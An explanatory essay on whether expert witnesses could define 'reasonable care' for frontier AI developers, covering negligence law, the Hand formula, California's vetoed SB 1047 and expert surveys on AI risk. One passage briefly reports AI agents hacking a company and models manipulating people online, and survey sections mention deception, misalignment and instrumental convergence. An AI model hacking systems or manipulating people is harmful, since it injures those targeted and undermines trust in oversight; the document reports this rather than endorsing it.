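# Whether expert evidence could define reasonable safeguards for frontier AI models

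## How do courts decide what "reasonable" care required?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, equip them with safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures meant to stop a model from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. Examples include filters that block requests for help with a weapon and tests for dangerous abilities before release. Laws and contracts often require "reasonable" care or safeguards without saying what these are. When a dispute over such a duty reaches court, each side commonly calls expert witnesses, whose specialised knowledge entitles them to give opinions in evidence, and a judge or jury decides with their help what the duty required. AI safety is a young field whose specialists disagree about a good deal, so it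 is an open question whether they could help courts define reasonable care for an AI developer as engineers do for a bridge builder.

Tort law, under which people who have suffered harm can sue those who caused it, has long required reasonable care by default. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that frontier developers in the United States already owe this care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not a legislature passes an AI statute. Each of the fifty states has its own version of the duty, and Britain and Canada have similar duties.

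### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes in advance what is allowed, so a driver doing 66 miles an hour where the limit is 65 has broken it. A standard, such as reasonable care, leaves someone to decide afterwards whether the conduct met it. California drivers must follow the rules in the state's Vehicle Code. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), the state's model jury instruction for driving cases, they must also use reasonable care in matters that the code does not cover.

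A rule is easier to follow and enforce, but whoever writes it has to know in advance what the danger will look like. The federal judge Learned Hand faced this problem in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), where he had to decide whether a barge's owner was at fault because its attendant, the bargee, was absent. The barge, the *Anna C*, had broken loose from a New York pier and hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee had been ashore for twenty-one hours. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak, and nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat. Hand found no general rule about when a bargee may leave his barge, because the danger changes with the weather and the harbour traffic. He held only that in those crowded wartime waters it was fair to require a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless he had an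 excuse.

Courts also use rules and standards together. If a defendant breaks a statutory safety rule, a court will often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness. Courts typically consider compliance with regulations necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, however, unless the legislature has said otherwise, according to van der Merwe and colleagues.

### What a claimant has to prove

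Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care. In the words of the New Mexico Supreme Court's *13-1601. Negligence (of all persons); definition* (2025), a negligent act is one that a reasonably prudent person would foresee "as involving an unreasonable risk of injury". Carelessness alone does not win a lawsuit, however. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, sets out the usual elements. Suppose that a criminal uses a model to write a computer worm, and the worm wrecks a hospital's machines. The hospital, suing the developer, would have to show that

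- the developer owed it a duty of care;
- the developer breached that duty, meaning that its conduct fell below the standard of care;
- the damage would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them was not too remote or unforeseeable;
- the hospital suffered an injury of a kind the law compensates, which in the main means bodily harm or damage to property.

The claimant carries the burden of proof, and the measure is the "preponderance of the evidence": more likely than not.

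Whether a defendant took reasonable care is the question of breach, which a jury ordinarily decides. The judge states the legal standard, and the jury applies it to the facts. In California, the judge instructs jurors that they "must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation, in wording that the law firm Nakase Wade reprints in *401. Basic Standard of Care*. The first question on the model verdict form in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence* (2025) is whether the defendant was negligent, and jurors need only mark yes or no to answer it.

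The reasonable person is an objective standard, not a description of the defendant. As Choi applies it, an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert who build AI models would both have to know what a reasonably prudent modeller knows. Neither could plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but neither would have to adopt cutting-edge research that practitioners do not yet use.

In practice, the parties argue about particular precautions. In *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc.* (Seventh Circuit, 1987), a guest at a resort hotel near Chicago sued after an intruder forced the sliding glass door of her room and attacked her. Her lawyers argued that the hotel should have checked that the door was locked, warned her to keep it locked, fitted a better lock, hired more than two guards for over 500 rooms, and closed off the walkway outside. The jury sided with the hotel, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.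 Someone suing an AI developer would need a similar list of precautions, and a reason why a careful developer would have taken each one.

### The Hand test

In *Carroll Towing*, Hand famously wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Liability depends on whether B is less than P multiplied by L.

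Precautions seldom remove a risk altogether, so P has to mean how much the precaution reduces the probability of harm, as Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. The test then requires a precaution when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on a filter for dangerous requests. The filter would lower the chance that someone uses the model to do $5 billion of harm from 2% to 1%, so expected harm would fall from $100 million (2% of $5 billion) to $50 million. Because the filter costs less than the $50 million of expected harm it prevents, the test requires it, and a developer that leaves it out has breached its duty.

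The test compares the filter's cost with the $50 million in expected harm that it prevents. A $60 million filter would cost less than the total expected harm of $100 million but more than the harm it prevents, so the developer could lawfully do without it. The same goes for a second filter that cost another $20 million and lowered the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.8%, since it would prevent only $10 million in expected harm. If the developer installs the first filter and the disaster happens anyway, the developer has not been negligent, and the victims bear the loss. Weil considers this a basic defect of the test because it lets people impose reasonable risks on strangers without paying for them.

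Small disagreements about the numbers can decide the case. The $20 million filter breaks even if it lowers the risk of disaster by 0.4 percentage points. One expert might put the risk with the filter at 1.5% and another at 1.7%. The developer is negligent on the first estimate, under which the filter prevents $25 million of expected harm, but not on the second, under which it prevents $15 million.

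*The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (Pandya, 2025) counts forgone gains as part of a precaution's cost. If a railway can electrify its tracks for $35,000 a year but would lose $210,000 in profit from enthusiasts who come to ride behind a coal engine, the full cost is $245,000. Similarly, a $20 million filter that turned away chemists and security researchers along with criminals, and so lost the developer $40 million of honest business, would cost $60 million. Perry (2024) argues that precautions may also expose the intended beneficiaries or third parties to different risks, or deprive them of benefits, and that courts have mostly ignored this. Claimants can strengthen their case by combining precautions. Pandya shows that two precautions that each fail the test can pass it together if each makes the other more effective.

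It is disputed how often courts use the Hand formula in practice. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, found that Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions and never used it to decide whether anyone was negligent. Model jury instructions almost never contain it. Wright argues that courts instead apply ideas of justice, including who is putting whom at risk and for whose benefit. The Seventh Circuit, in an opinion by Richard Posner, the formula's best-known champion, treated it as a restatement of the ordinary negligence test, but conceded that the parties rarely give jurors the figures and that jurors would go on "intuiting rather than measuring the factors". Wright's count is a good reason to doubt that jurors calculate negligence with the formula. It is a weaker objection to using the formula to sort evidence, because jurors who never see the formula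 will still hear about the likelihood and severity of harm and the cost of precautions.

### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. About midnight on the 8th, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next day a gale blew up off New Jersey, and two of the barges were lost with their cargoes. The weather bureau at Arlington had forecast "fresh to strong" winds in its evening broadcast, but neither tug received it. The masters had their own radio sets aboard, but these were not working. The owner had not supplied any, and only one line on that coast equipped its tugs with radios.

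In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) did not accept a tug owner's having done what nearly everyone did as a sufficient defence. He acknowledged that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". The court formally held the tugs unseaworthy because they lacked proper radio sets. The opinion's lasting importance is in negligence law, where it is cited for the principle that custom, meaning what firms in a field usually do, is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof of it.

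Custom cuts both ways. Courts generally treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. A defendant who did follow them has evidence of ordinary care, but the New Mexico jury instruction that NMOneSource publishes adds that this "is not conclusive". (Medicine is the great exception: under the customary care standard, courts judge doctors by the accepted practice of their profession.)

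*The T.J. Hooper* was an easier case for the claimants than its reputation suggests. Some tugs had radio sets and some did not, so Hand had no settled custom to override and could say that those who thought the device necessary "were right, and the others too slack". Read broadly, this would allow a court to judge all other AI developers by the safeguard of one cautious rival. But the radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a safeguard that exists only as a promising research result is much further from being a "new and available" device.

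### What experts can supply, and what they cannot

The decision in the tug case depended on three kinds of fact, and an expert on AI safeguards could testify about each if the judge admitted the evidence.

There was the practice of other operators. For the filter, this means whether other developers run one like it and on which models.

Feasibility and cost also mattered. Hand noted that a suitable radio was inexpensive. An engineer could likewise estimate the filter's cost and how many legitimate requests it would refuse. Evidence of custom may also help show whether a safeguard is feasible and what it would cost. In a 2018 ruling on product design, summarised by the law firm Severson (2018), the California Supreme Court held that evidence of industry practice is generally inadmissible to prove a design safe merely because all manufacturers share it, but may bear on the feasibility and cost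 of alternatives.

The court also had to consider how much a working radio would have reduced the risk to the barges. Hand had unusually good evidence on this. Four other tows had put in at the Breakwater that afternoon, when only the milder morning forecast was out, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have done the same had he received the evening forecast. Hand remarked that courts seldom have such evidence from "impartial experts, formed in the very circumstances". For the filter, a court would have to decide whether it really cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, and there is no long record of $5 billion AI disasters from which to estimate that. Hand came to think the difficulty was a general one. In *Moisan v. Loftus et al* (1949), a case about a truck that skidded on ice, he wrote that care is the only one of the three factors "ever susceptible of quantitative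 estimate, and often that is not", and that formulas serve at most to show which factor matters in a given case. His view is too pessimistic for harms that insurers see every day, but it fits rare catastrophes rather well.

Suppose, though, that the experts agreed on every figure. Someone would still have to decide whether a company may expose strangers to a 1% chance of a $5 billion harm, and the engineering does not contain the answer. If part of the $5 billion stands for deaths, somebody has put a price on a life. Somebody has also assumed that a dollar saved by the developer offsets a dollar of risk to people who gain nothing from the product. In *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940) Hand called the balance a "choice between incommensurables", and said that the law gives it to juries because their decision is the most likely to match "commonly accepted standards, real or fancied". (His court then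 overturned the jury's verdict in that very case, so judges keep some control. The Supreme Court later reversed him on other grounds.)

Judges have disagreed about whether the difficulty of taking precautions should matter. In the English case of *Bolton v. Stone*, which Weil discusses, a cricket ball hit a woman outside her home. Lord Reid thought that the difficulty of preventing such accidents should not count. If cricket could not be played on a ground without substantial risk to others, he reasoned, nobody should play there. He found for the cricketers because the risk was extremely small. A juror who reasoned as he did might find a developer negligent for leaving out even the $60 million filter. Choosing between these approaches requires a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and expertise in machine learning gives nobody special authority to make it.

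### How much of the duty a court can verify

A fact is verifiable if a court or other third party, not just the parties themselves, can establish it to its own satisfaction. Verifiability matters because a court can enforce a duty only so far as it can tell whether the defendant performed it.

A court applying a rule such as "run this filter on every request" needs to make only one finding, which server logs might settle. A duty to have *reasonable* safeguards requires several findings, some much harder to prove than others. The court can verify whether the developer ran the filter and, more or less, what it cost. The drop in risk is an estimate on which honest specialists may differ, and the developer's own staff may know of weaknesses in the filter that no outsider can demonstrate. Whether the remaining risk was acceptable is a judgment for the judge or jury to make, rather than a fact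 that evidence can prove. A vague duty is therefore only partly verifiable, even with capable witnesses.

The way courts judge care will affect developers well before any trial. Weil explains that when courts make small errors in judging care, potential defendants tend to take too much of it, because a little extra greatly reduces their chance of losing. When the errors are large, they tend to take too little, because extra care does little to change the outcome. The size of courts' errors about AI safeguards would depend on how far the field can agree on what works and how to measure it. Choi is doubtful about such agreement, because long efforts to define "reasonable" development practices for ordinary software have left rival camps and little proof that any one approach is safer. He notes that the US government acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement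 methods" in its own framework for managing AI risk.

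## Why did critics of SB 1047 say its "reasonable care" duty could not be applied?

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on frontier developers. California's legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Several opponents argued that nobody yet knew what careful development of such models looked like, so nobody could tell a developer or a court whether it had taken place.

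### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of them. It targeted "critical harm" that a model caused or materially enabled. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human supervision, as well as other comparably serious harms.

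Section 22603 required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify protections that, if they worked as planned, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It also had to include a testing procedure and be specific enough that an outsider could readily check whether the developer had followed it.

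Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let third parties repeat the tests, and "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards". From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year.

The same section banned the release of a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The ban applied even if the developer had done everything a careful company could do.

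Developers also had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US AI Safety Institute within it, California's Government Operations Agency and other reputable standard-setters. A developer could depart from the guidance without automatically breaking the law, but following it did not provide a safe harbour, which is a rule that protects defendants who followed a named standard.

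In effect, each developer would have written its own rules, and a court would have judged them by the standard of reasonable care. The court could have checked a company's records to see whether it had run the tests it promised, but deciding whether those were the right tests would have been harder. The bill was somewhat circular on this point, because the protocol had to be good enough to satisfy reasonable care, and reasonable care depended in part on how good the protocol was.

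The attorney general could sue for violations and seek damages and injunctions. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and 30% for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

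### The four factors

Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, all "relevant but not conclusive".

The first was the quality of the protocol, which a court could hardly assess without experts. Jurors can see that a document is vague, but they cannot tell whether its test for knowledge of biological weapons would catch a dangerous model. A machine learning specialist might need a biologist's help to tell them.

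The next factor was the extent to which the developer "faithfully implemented and followed" the protocol. This is mostly an ordinary question of fact. If the protocol required a round of testing before every release and the company skipped one, logs, emails and employees' testimony can prove it. A technical witness might have to explain the logs, but would not need a theory of AI safety.

Under the third factor, the court would ask whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models, both as written and as carried out. This is evidence of custom, and an expert would be needed to say which models are comparable and to compare protocols that may test for different dangers and set different thresholds. The bill would have made the comparison easier by requiring developers to publish their protocols, though with redactions to protect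 public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information. Rival developers would still hold most of the evidence of how well they carried out their own protocols.

Still, the comparison requires less scientific knowledge than the first factor does. An expert may be able to say that one company tests less often than its rivals, and against weaker attackers, without knowing how much any of them has reduced the chance of a disaster. But the comparison cannot show that the best protocol in the industry is good enough. Because the factor was not conclusive, a court could have followed *The T.J. Hooper* and found that every developer had failed to take reasonable care.

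The last factor was how well and how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm. Jurors could recognise a missing record or an ignored staff warning without help, but they would need an expert to say whether the testers had tried hard enough to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

None of the four factors addresses how far a particular safeguard would have lowered the probability of harm, which is usually the hardest quantity to estimate in the Hand test. An earlier list came closer to addressing it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill in June contained five factors for drafting model jury instructions, including whether full compliance with the protocol "might plausibly have avoided" the harm. The final list focused on the developer's conduct, about which there would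 be more evidence. But the ban on release would still have required a court to assess the risk itself.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Many of the best-known criticisms concerned earlier drafts, some of which asked for a good deal more than reasonable care.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the version of 20 March, under which a developer had to determine before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. If it could not, it had to implement all "covered guidance", which included government guidance, industry best practices and any safety standards "commonly or generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector". Expert opinion would thus have bound developers directly, on the assumption that experts agreed and that developers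 could find out what they agreed on.

By June the test was whether the developer could provide "reasonable assurance" of safety, which the draft defined as less than full or practical certainty. That month the Assembly committee also amended the bill so that developers had to consider guidance rather than implement it.

On 15 August Wiener amended the bill again, replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout and adding the factors for judging it. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, justified the new standard on the grounds that models can behave unexpectedly, nobody can foresee every harm, and reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law. The amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it, and dropped the Frontier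 Model Division, a regulator that earlier drafts would have created.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" mattered for the argument about immature science because assurance concerns the model, whereas care concerns the developer's conduct. If nobody knows how to measure a danger, a company cannot give assurance about it, but it can still take care by running the best tests available and leaving a margin for what they may miss. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) likewise concludes that the change probably made the standard less rigorous but more legally certain, because "reasonable care" has hundreds of years of precedent behind it.

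### The argument from an immature science

Critics argued that a court can apply a vague duty only by relying on something more definite, such as an accepted practice or a reliable measurement of risk, and that AI safety had neither. They concluded that a court would have to guess what reasonable care required, and that a developer could not know its duty in advance.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, argued for the second premise in a letter to Wiener of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy", and its standards, benchmarks and evaluations "significantly underdeveloped". She wrote that developers had no standardised evaluations to confirm that a system could cause a critical harm, and that the bill nevertheless based liability on guidance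 that did not exist. The dates of the drafts in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) show that she was writing about the version of 3 July, which still required "reasonable assurance". She overstated the bill's requirements when she wrote that firms had to "adhere" to the guidance, because the June amendments had already changed this to considering it.

Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on 15 August, arguing that the bill's technical solutions depended on standards still in development (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). They sent the letter before the committee adopted that day's amendments. Four days later, Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo considered the amended text and remained opposed. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the Assembly that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge"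 and that the field disagreed about its own scope, taxonomies and definitions. They cited as a major example a dispute over whether large language models really develop "emergent" abilities. That dispute bears on how to predict what a model will be able to do, but much less on whether a company was careless to release a model without a filter or to ignore the results of its own tests.

Two trade bodies, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), made the argument most fully, and they were addressing the bill's final text. Their *Request for Veto of SB 1047*, dated 30 August 2024, said the bill assumed that developers could assure the safety of their models under threat of liability, and hence that standards existed for measuring the risks of misuse and error. "That is simply not the case", they wrote. They said that measurement science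 was in its infancy and that developers would face "perpetually uncertain liability". But they also described a duty to "anticipate and mitigate every way" that someone might misuse a model, and reasonable care has never required anyone to foresee everything.

Other critics read the bill the same way. Brookings cites a letter in which Caltech researchers called the required confidence in a model's safety "virtually impossible" to reach. At that time the bill required reasonable assurance and expressly did not require certainty.

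Some of the opposition to "reasonable care" had little to do with the state of the science. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), signed by eight business and policy groups, objected specifically to the phrase. The Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) dates the letter to 28 August. The groups argued that developers cannot control what users do with a model, so the law should pursue the people who misuse it. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, had made a similar argument about the spring draft, saying that a developer "could not foresee, let alone block" every harmful use. Even a perfect test for dangerous capabilities would not answer this objection, because it concerns who should be responsible for a criminal's acts.

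The first premise overstates the law. Hand had no general rule about bargees and no settled custom about radios, yet he decided each case by asking about a specific precaution in specific circumstances. A court also does not have to guess when the evidence is insufficient, because the claimant then loses. The complaint about developers is more persuasive. A company deciding in 2025 how much testing to do would have wanted to know how much was enough, and the bill did not specify this.

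### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic, which would have had to comply with the bill, made the same point from experience. In a letter of 23 July 2024 to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the company described AI safety as "a nascent field where best practices are the subject of original scientific research". It had spent months on its own safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities in a model trigger which tests and safeguards, and its chief executive had helped to draft it. When staff first applied the framework to a product launch, they still found many ambiguities. The company called such policies "wet clay" and wrote that the state might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

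Anthropic therefore concluded that the state should not enforce its own standards before any harm had happened. It proposed that developers of models costing over $100 million be required to publish a protocol but be free to choose its contents. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only against a company that failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer whose protocol was weaker than best practice or the applicable standards would share liability if that weakness had played a material part in causing the harm. The quality of the protocol would be a factor in deciding whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care".

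So Anthropic wanted courts to compare protocols with best practices, which it had called a matter for original research. One way to reconcile these positions is that Anthropic expected best practices to emerge as companies published and revised their protocols, so a court ruling some years later would have more to compare a protocol with. Another is that a court has a narrower job than a regulator. A regulator writing rules in advance has to consider every danger at once, whereas a court ruling after a disaster knows which danger materialised and which safeguard failed, and can ask whether a careful developer would have had a better one.

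The difficulty would remain even with hindsight, because the court would have to judge the developer by what a careful company could have known when it released the model. For an early disaster, that would mean relying on the unsettled practices of the time. Developers would also have to predict the court's view years ahead, which is the uncertainty that SIIA and CTA complained about. Anthropic's letter is good evidence that a regulator could not have written sound detailed rules in 2024, but it lends little support to the claim that courts could not apply a standard of reasonable care, since the company was asking them to do so.

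The August amendments gave Anthropic part of what it wanted. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He listed "clarifying the standard of care" among the benefits. He now argued that, because the field was young, legislators should avoid detailed prescriptions but still give companies a reason to invest in the missing science. He thought liability tied to the quality of companies' protocols would provide that reason, and that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years.

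He also worried about people who would have to apply the standard before anything had gone wrong. Auditors would have to check compliance with every requirement, including those that used the words "reasonable care", and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the whole bill by injunction. Calvin answered that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. That test is hard to meet, but a judge deciding whether to stop a release would have had no accident to examine and would have relied heavily on experts' forecasts.

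### What the bill's defenders answered

The most direct reply to these critics was that tort law already imposed the duty, and that the bill would mainly have clarified what it involves. Brookings made this point before the veto, and Kohler and Klaus (2024) made it afterwards in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. If courts could not apply such a duty to frontier models, defeating SB 1047 would leave the same problem in existing negligence law, without the bill's list of factors to help courts.

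This refutes the claim that the standard was new, but the bill did more than restate existing law. An ordinary negligence suit begins with an injury. SB 1047 would have added audits, annual statements of compliance, a ban on releasing some models and a state power to seek injunctions, all of which could require someone to judge what was reasonable before anyone had been hurt. Kohler and Klaus acknowledge that the bill would have broadened the state's authority. The reply therefore works well for lawsuits after a disaster but less well for the provisions that troubled Anthropic.

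A second group of defenders saw vagueness as an advantage. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, a newsletter post about an earlier draft that still required developers to follow "all covered guidance", conceded that AI safety has no "bright lines" and argued that a flexible standard suits the field for that reason. Developers would have to take the care expected of a normal organisation facing risks on that scale, but would not have to guarantee safety or take every conceivable precaution. The duty would become more demanding as knowledge improves, without a new statute. But a developer would learn exactly what the duty had required only when a court ruled. A cautious company could have partly protected itself by following its own protocol and doing at least as much as its rivals, since both would have counted in its favour under the second and third factors, but neither would have guaranteed that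 it won.

Wiener disputed the claim that there was no guidance. His *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), sent to Lofgren on 11 August, cited a detailed NIST draft on managing the misuse of powerful models and commitments that leading developers had made at a summit in Seoul that May. He argued that the bill could evolve with best practices and NIST's standards because it referred to them, and that legislators would never legislate if they waited for completely clear standards.

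Developers would not have started from nothing, but a draft and a set of voluntary commitments are still some way from an accepted practice. Penalties would have applied to violations from 1 January 2026, but the Government Operations Agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue its first guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. For up to a year, a court would have had to rely on whatever industry and NIST had produced. The agency's guidance could have spelled out more specific components of the duties in section 22603. It had to be consistent with federal guidance and approved by the nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which had a seat for an expert in AI safety.

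### Did the veto rest on this objection?

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to which models the bill covered, and never mentioned reasonable care or said that courts would be unable to apply the duty. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

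Part of Newsom's veto message overlaps with the critics' argument. He wrote that strategies for addressing catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving", and that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that, with the veto, he announced he was working with the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others on guardrails, including a science-based analysis of frontier models and their risks. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren welcomed the decision and repeated that any framework for AI risk should be "based on empirical data". In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and complained that the governor had faulted it both for going too far and for not going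 far enough.

But doubting the evidence for a law is different from doubting that a court could apply it. Newsom also wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that bad actors should face "clear and enforceable" consequences. These statements suggest he did not think it was still impossible to judge a safety protocol. His veto left frontier developers in California under the ordinary law of negligence, without the bill's four factors for judging their care. SB 53, the narrower law he signed in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure.

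## What do AI safety experts agree on, and what do they dispute?

Lofgren and the trade bodies that opposed SB 1047 described AI safety as a field without agreed standards or measurements. Experts may disagree about which hazards are real, what steps a careful developer takes, how to measure a model's danger and the effect of a safeguard, or how much protection is enough, and each disagreement matters to a court in a different way. The evidence suggests broad agreement on the hazards and the general steps, much less on measurement, and very little on how much protection is enough.

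### Which hazards are real

The fullest recent evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue unintended goals, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

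On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments took no further measures against them. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, and 21.0% for people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Even assuming sensible countermeasures, the panel's average estimate for every risk was at least 5%.

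The experts behind these averages disagree a good deal. Saeri and colleagues report that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely the catastrophic outcomes are, especially where there is no historical record, as with misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). The range of 16.9% to 26.4% reported with the 21.5% figure is the statistical uncertainty in the panel's average, not the spread of individual opinions, which is much wider.

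People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 academics, industry professionals and safety researchers ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). More than three quarters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They disagreed about whether to think of advanced AI as a controllable tool or as an agent that people might fail to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from people not knowing each other's arguments.

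For some hazards, there is now evidence beyond opinion. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) mentions that hundreds of OpenAI's agents recently hacked the AI company Hugging Face and that Anthropic's models recently manipulated people on the internet.

A harm can be foreseeable in negligence law even if experts disagree about its probability. A developer would now have trouble persuading a court that a cyberattack was unforeseeable. Foreseeability would be harder to establish for a catastrophe caused by misalignment, because a defendant could find qualified people to say that the risk was speculative, though it could hardly claim that nobody had raised the possibility.

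### What a careful developer does

The classic survey on good practice is now more than three years old. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, sent 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do to 92 experts in those companies, universities and civil society. Fifty-one replied, a response rate of 55%. Of these, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly that the companies should

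- assess a model's risks before releasing it;
- test it for dangerous capabilities;
- have third parties audit it;
- restrict unsafe uses;
- carry out red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

Schuett and colleagues asked what companies ought to do, and wrote that best practices had "not yet emerged". Their result is evidence of professional opinion in 2023, not of customary practice at the time. Companies have since made commitments on at least one of the five items. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

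With agreement this wide, an expert could testify with some confidence that a careful developer does not release a frontier model without testing it for dangerous capabilities. That would be enough to decide a case against a company that had done no such tests. It would not help much with a company that had done some. Two employees could do "red teaming" in an afternoon, or a specialist firm could spend three months on it, and nearly everyone who endorsed the practice in 2023 could have had a different amount in mind. The survey's headline result does not establish which tests to run or what result should stop a release. (Developers' own safety frameworks do address these points, but in different ways.)

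Experts largely agree on practices, but estimates of catastrophic risk vary widely. Saeri and colleagues compare their panel's figures with those from forecasting tournaments, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The figures are not directly comparable because the tournaments set a much higher threshold, 800 million deaths in one case. Saeri and colleagues' panel was also made up of subject experts, who they note often give much higher probabilities for extreme events than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction.

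Experts who disagree this much about the risk can still agree that a company should test its models, because testing is cheap compared with the harm. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from a developer's model at 20% and another puts it at 0.1%, and both think a testing programme would cut the chance by a tenth. The programme prevents $2 billion of expected harm on the first estimate and $10 million on the second. If it costs $5 million, the Hand test requires it on either estimate. If the precaution is instead a release delay that has the same effect but costs $500 million, the test requires it only on the first estimate. Expert agreement is therefore likely to help courts most with cheap precautions, and experts are likely to disagree about the expensive ones that companies have most reason to resist.

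### Measuring the danger and the effect of safeguards

A court that wanted more than a list of good practices would need to know how dangerous the model was and how much a given safeguard would have helped. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but they are less reliable for ruling one out. When a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out.

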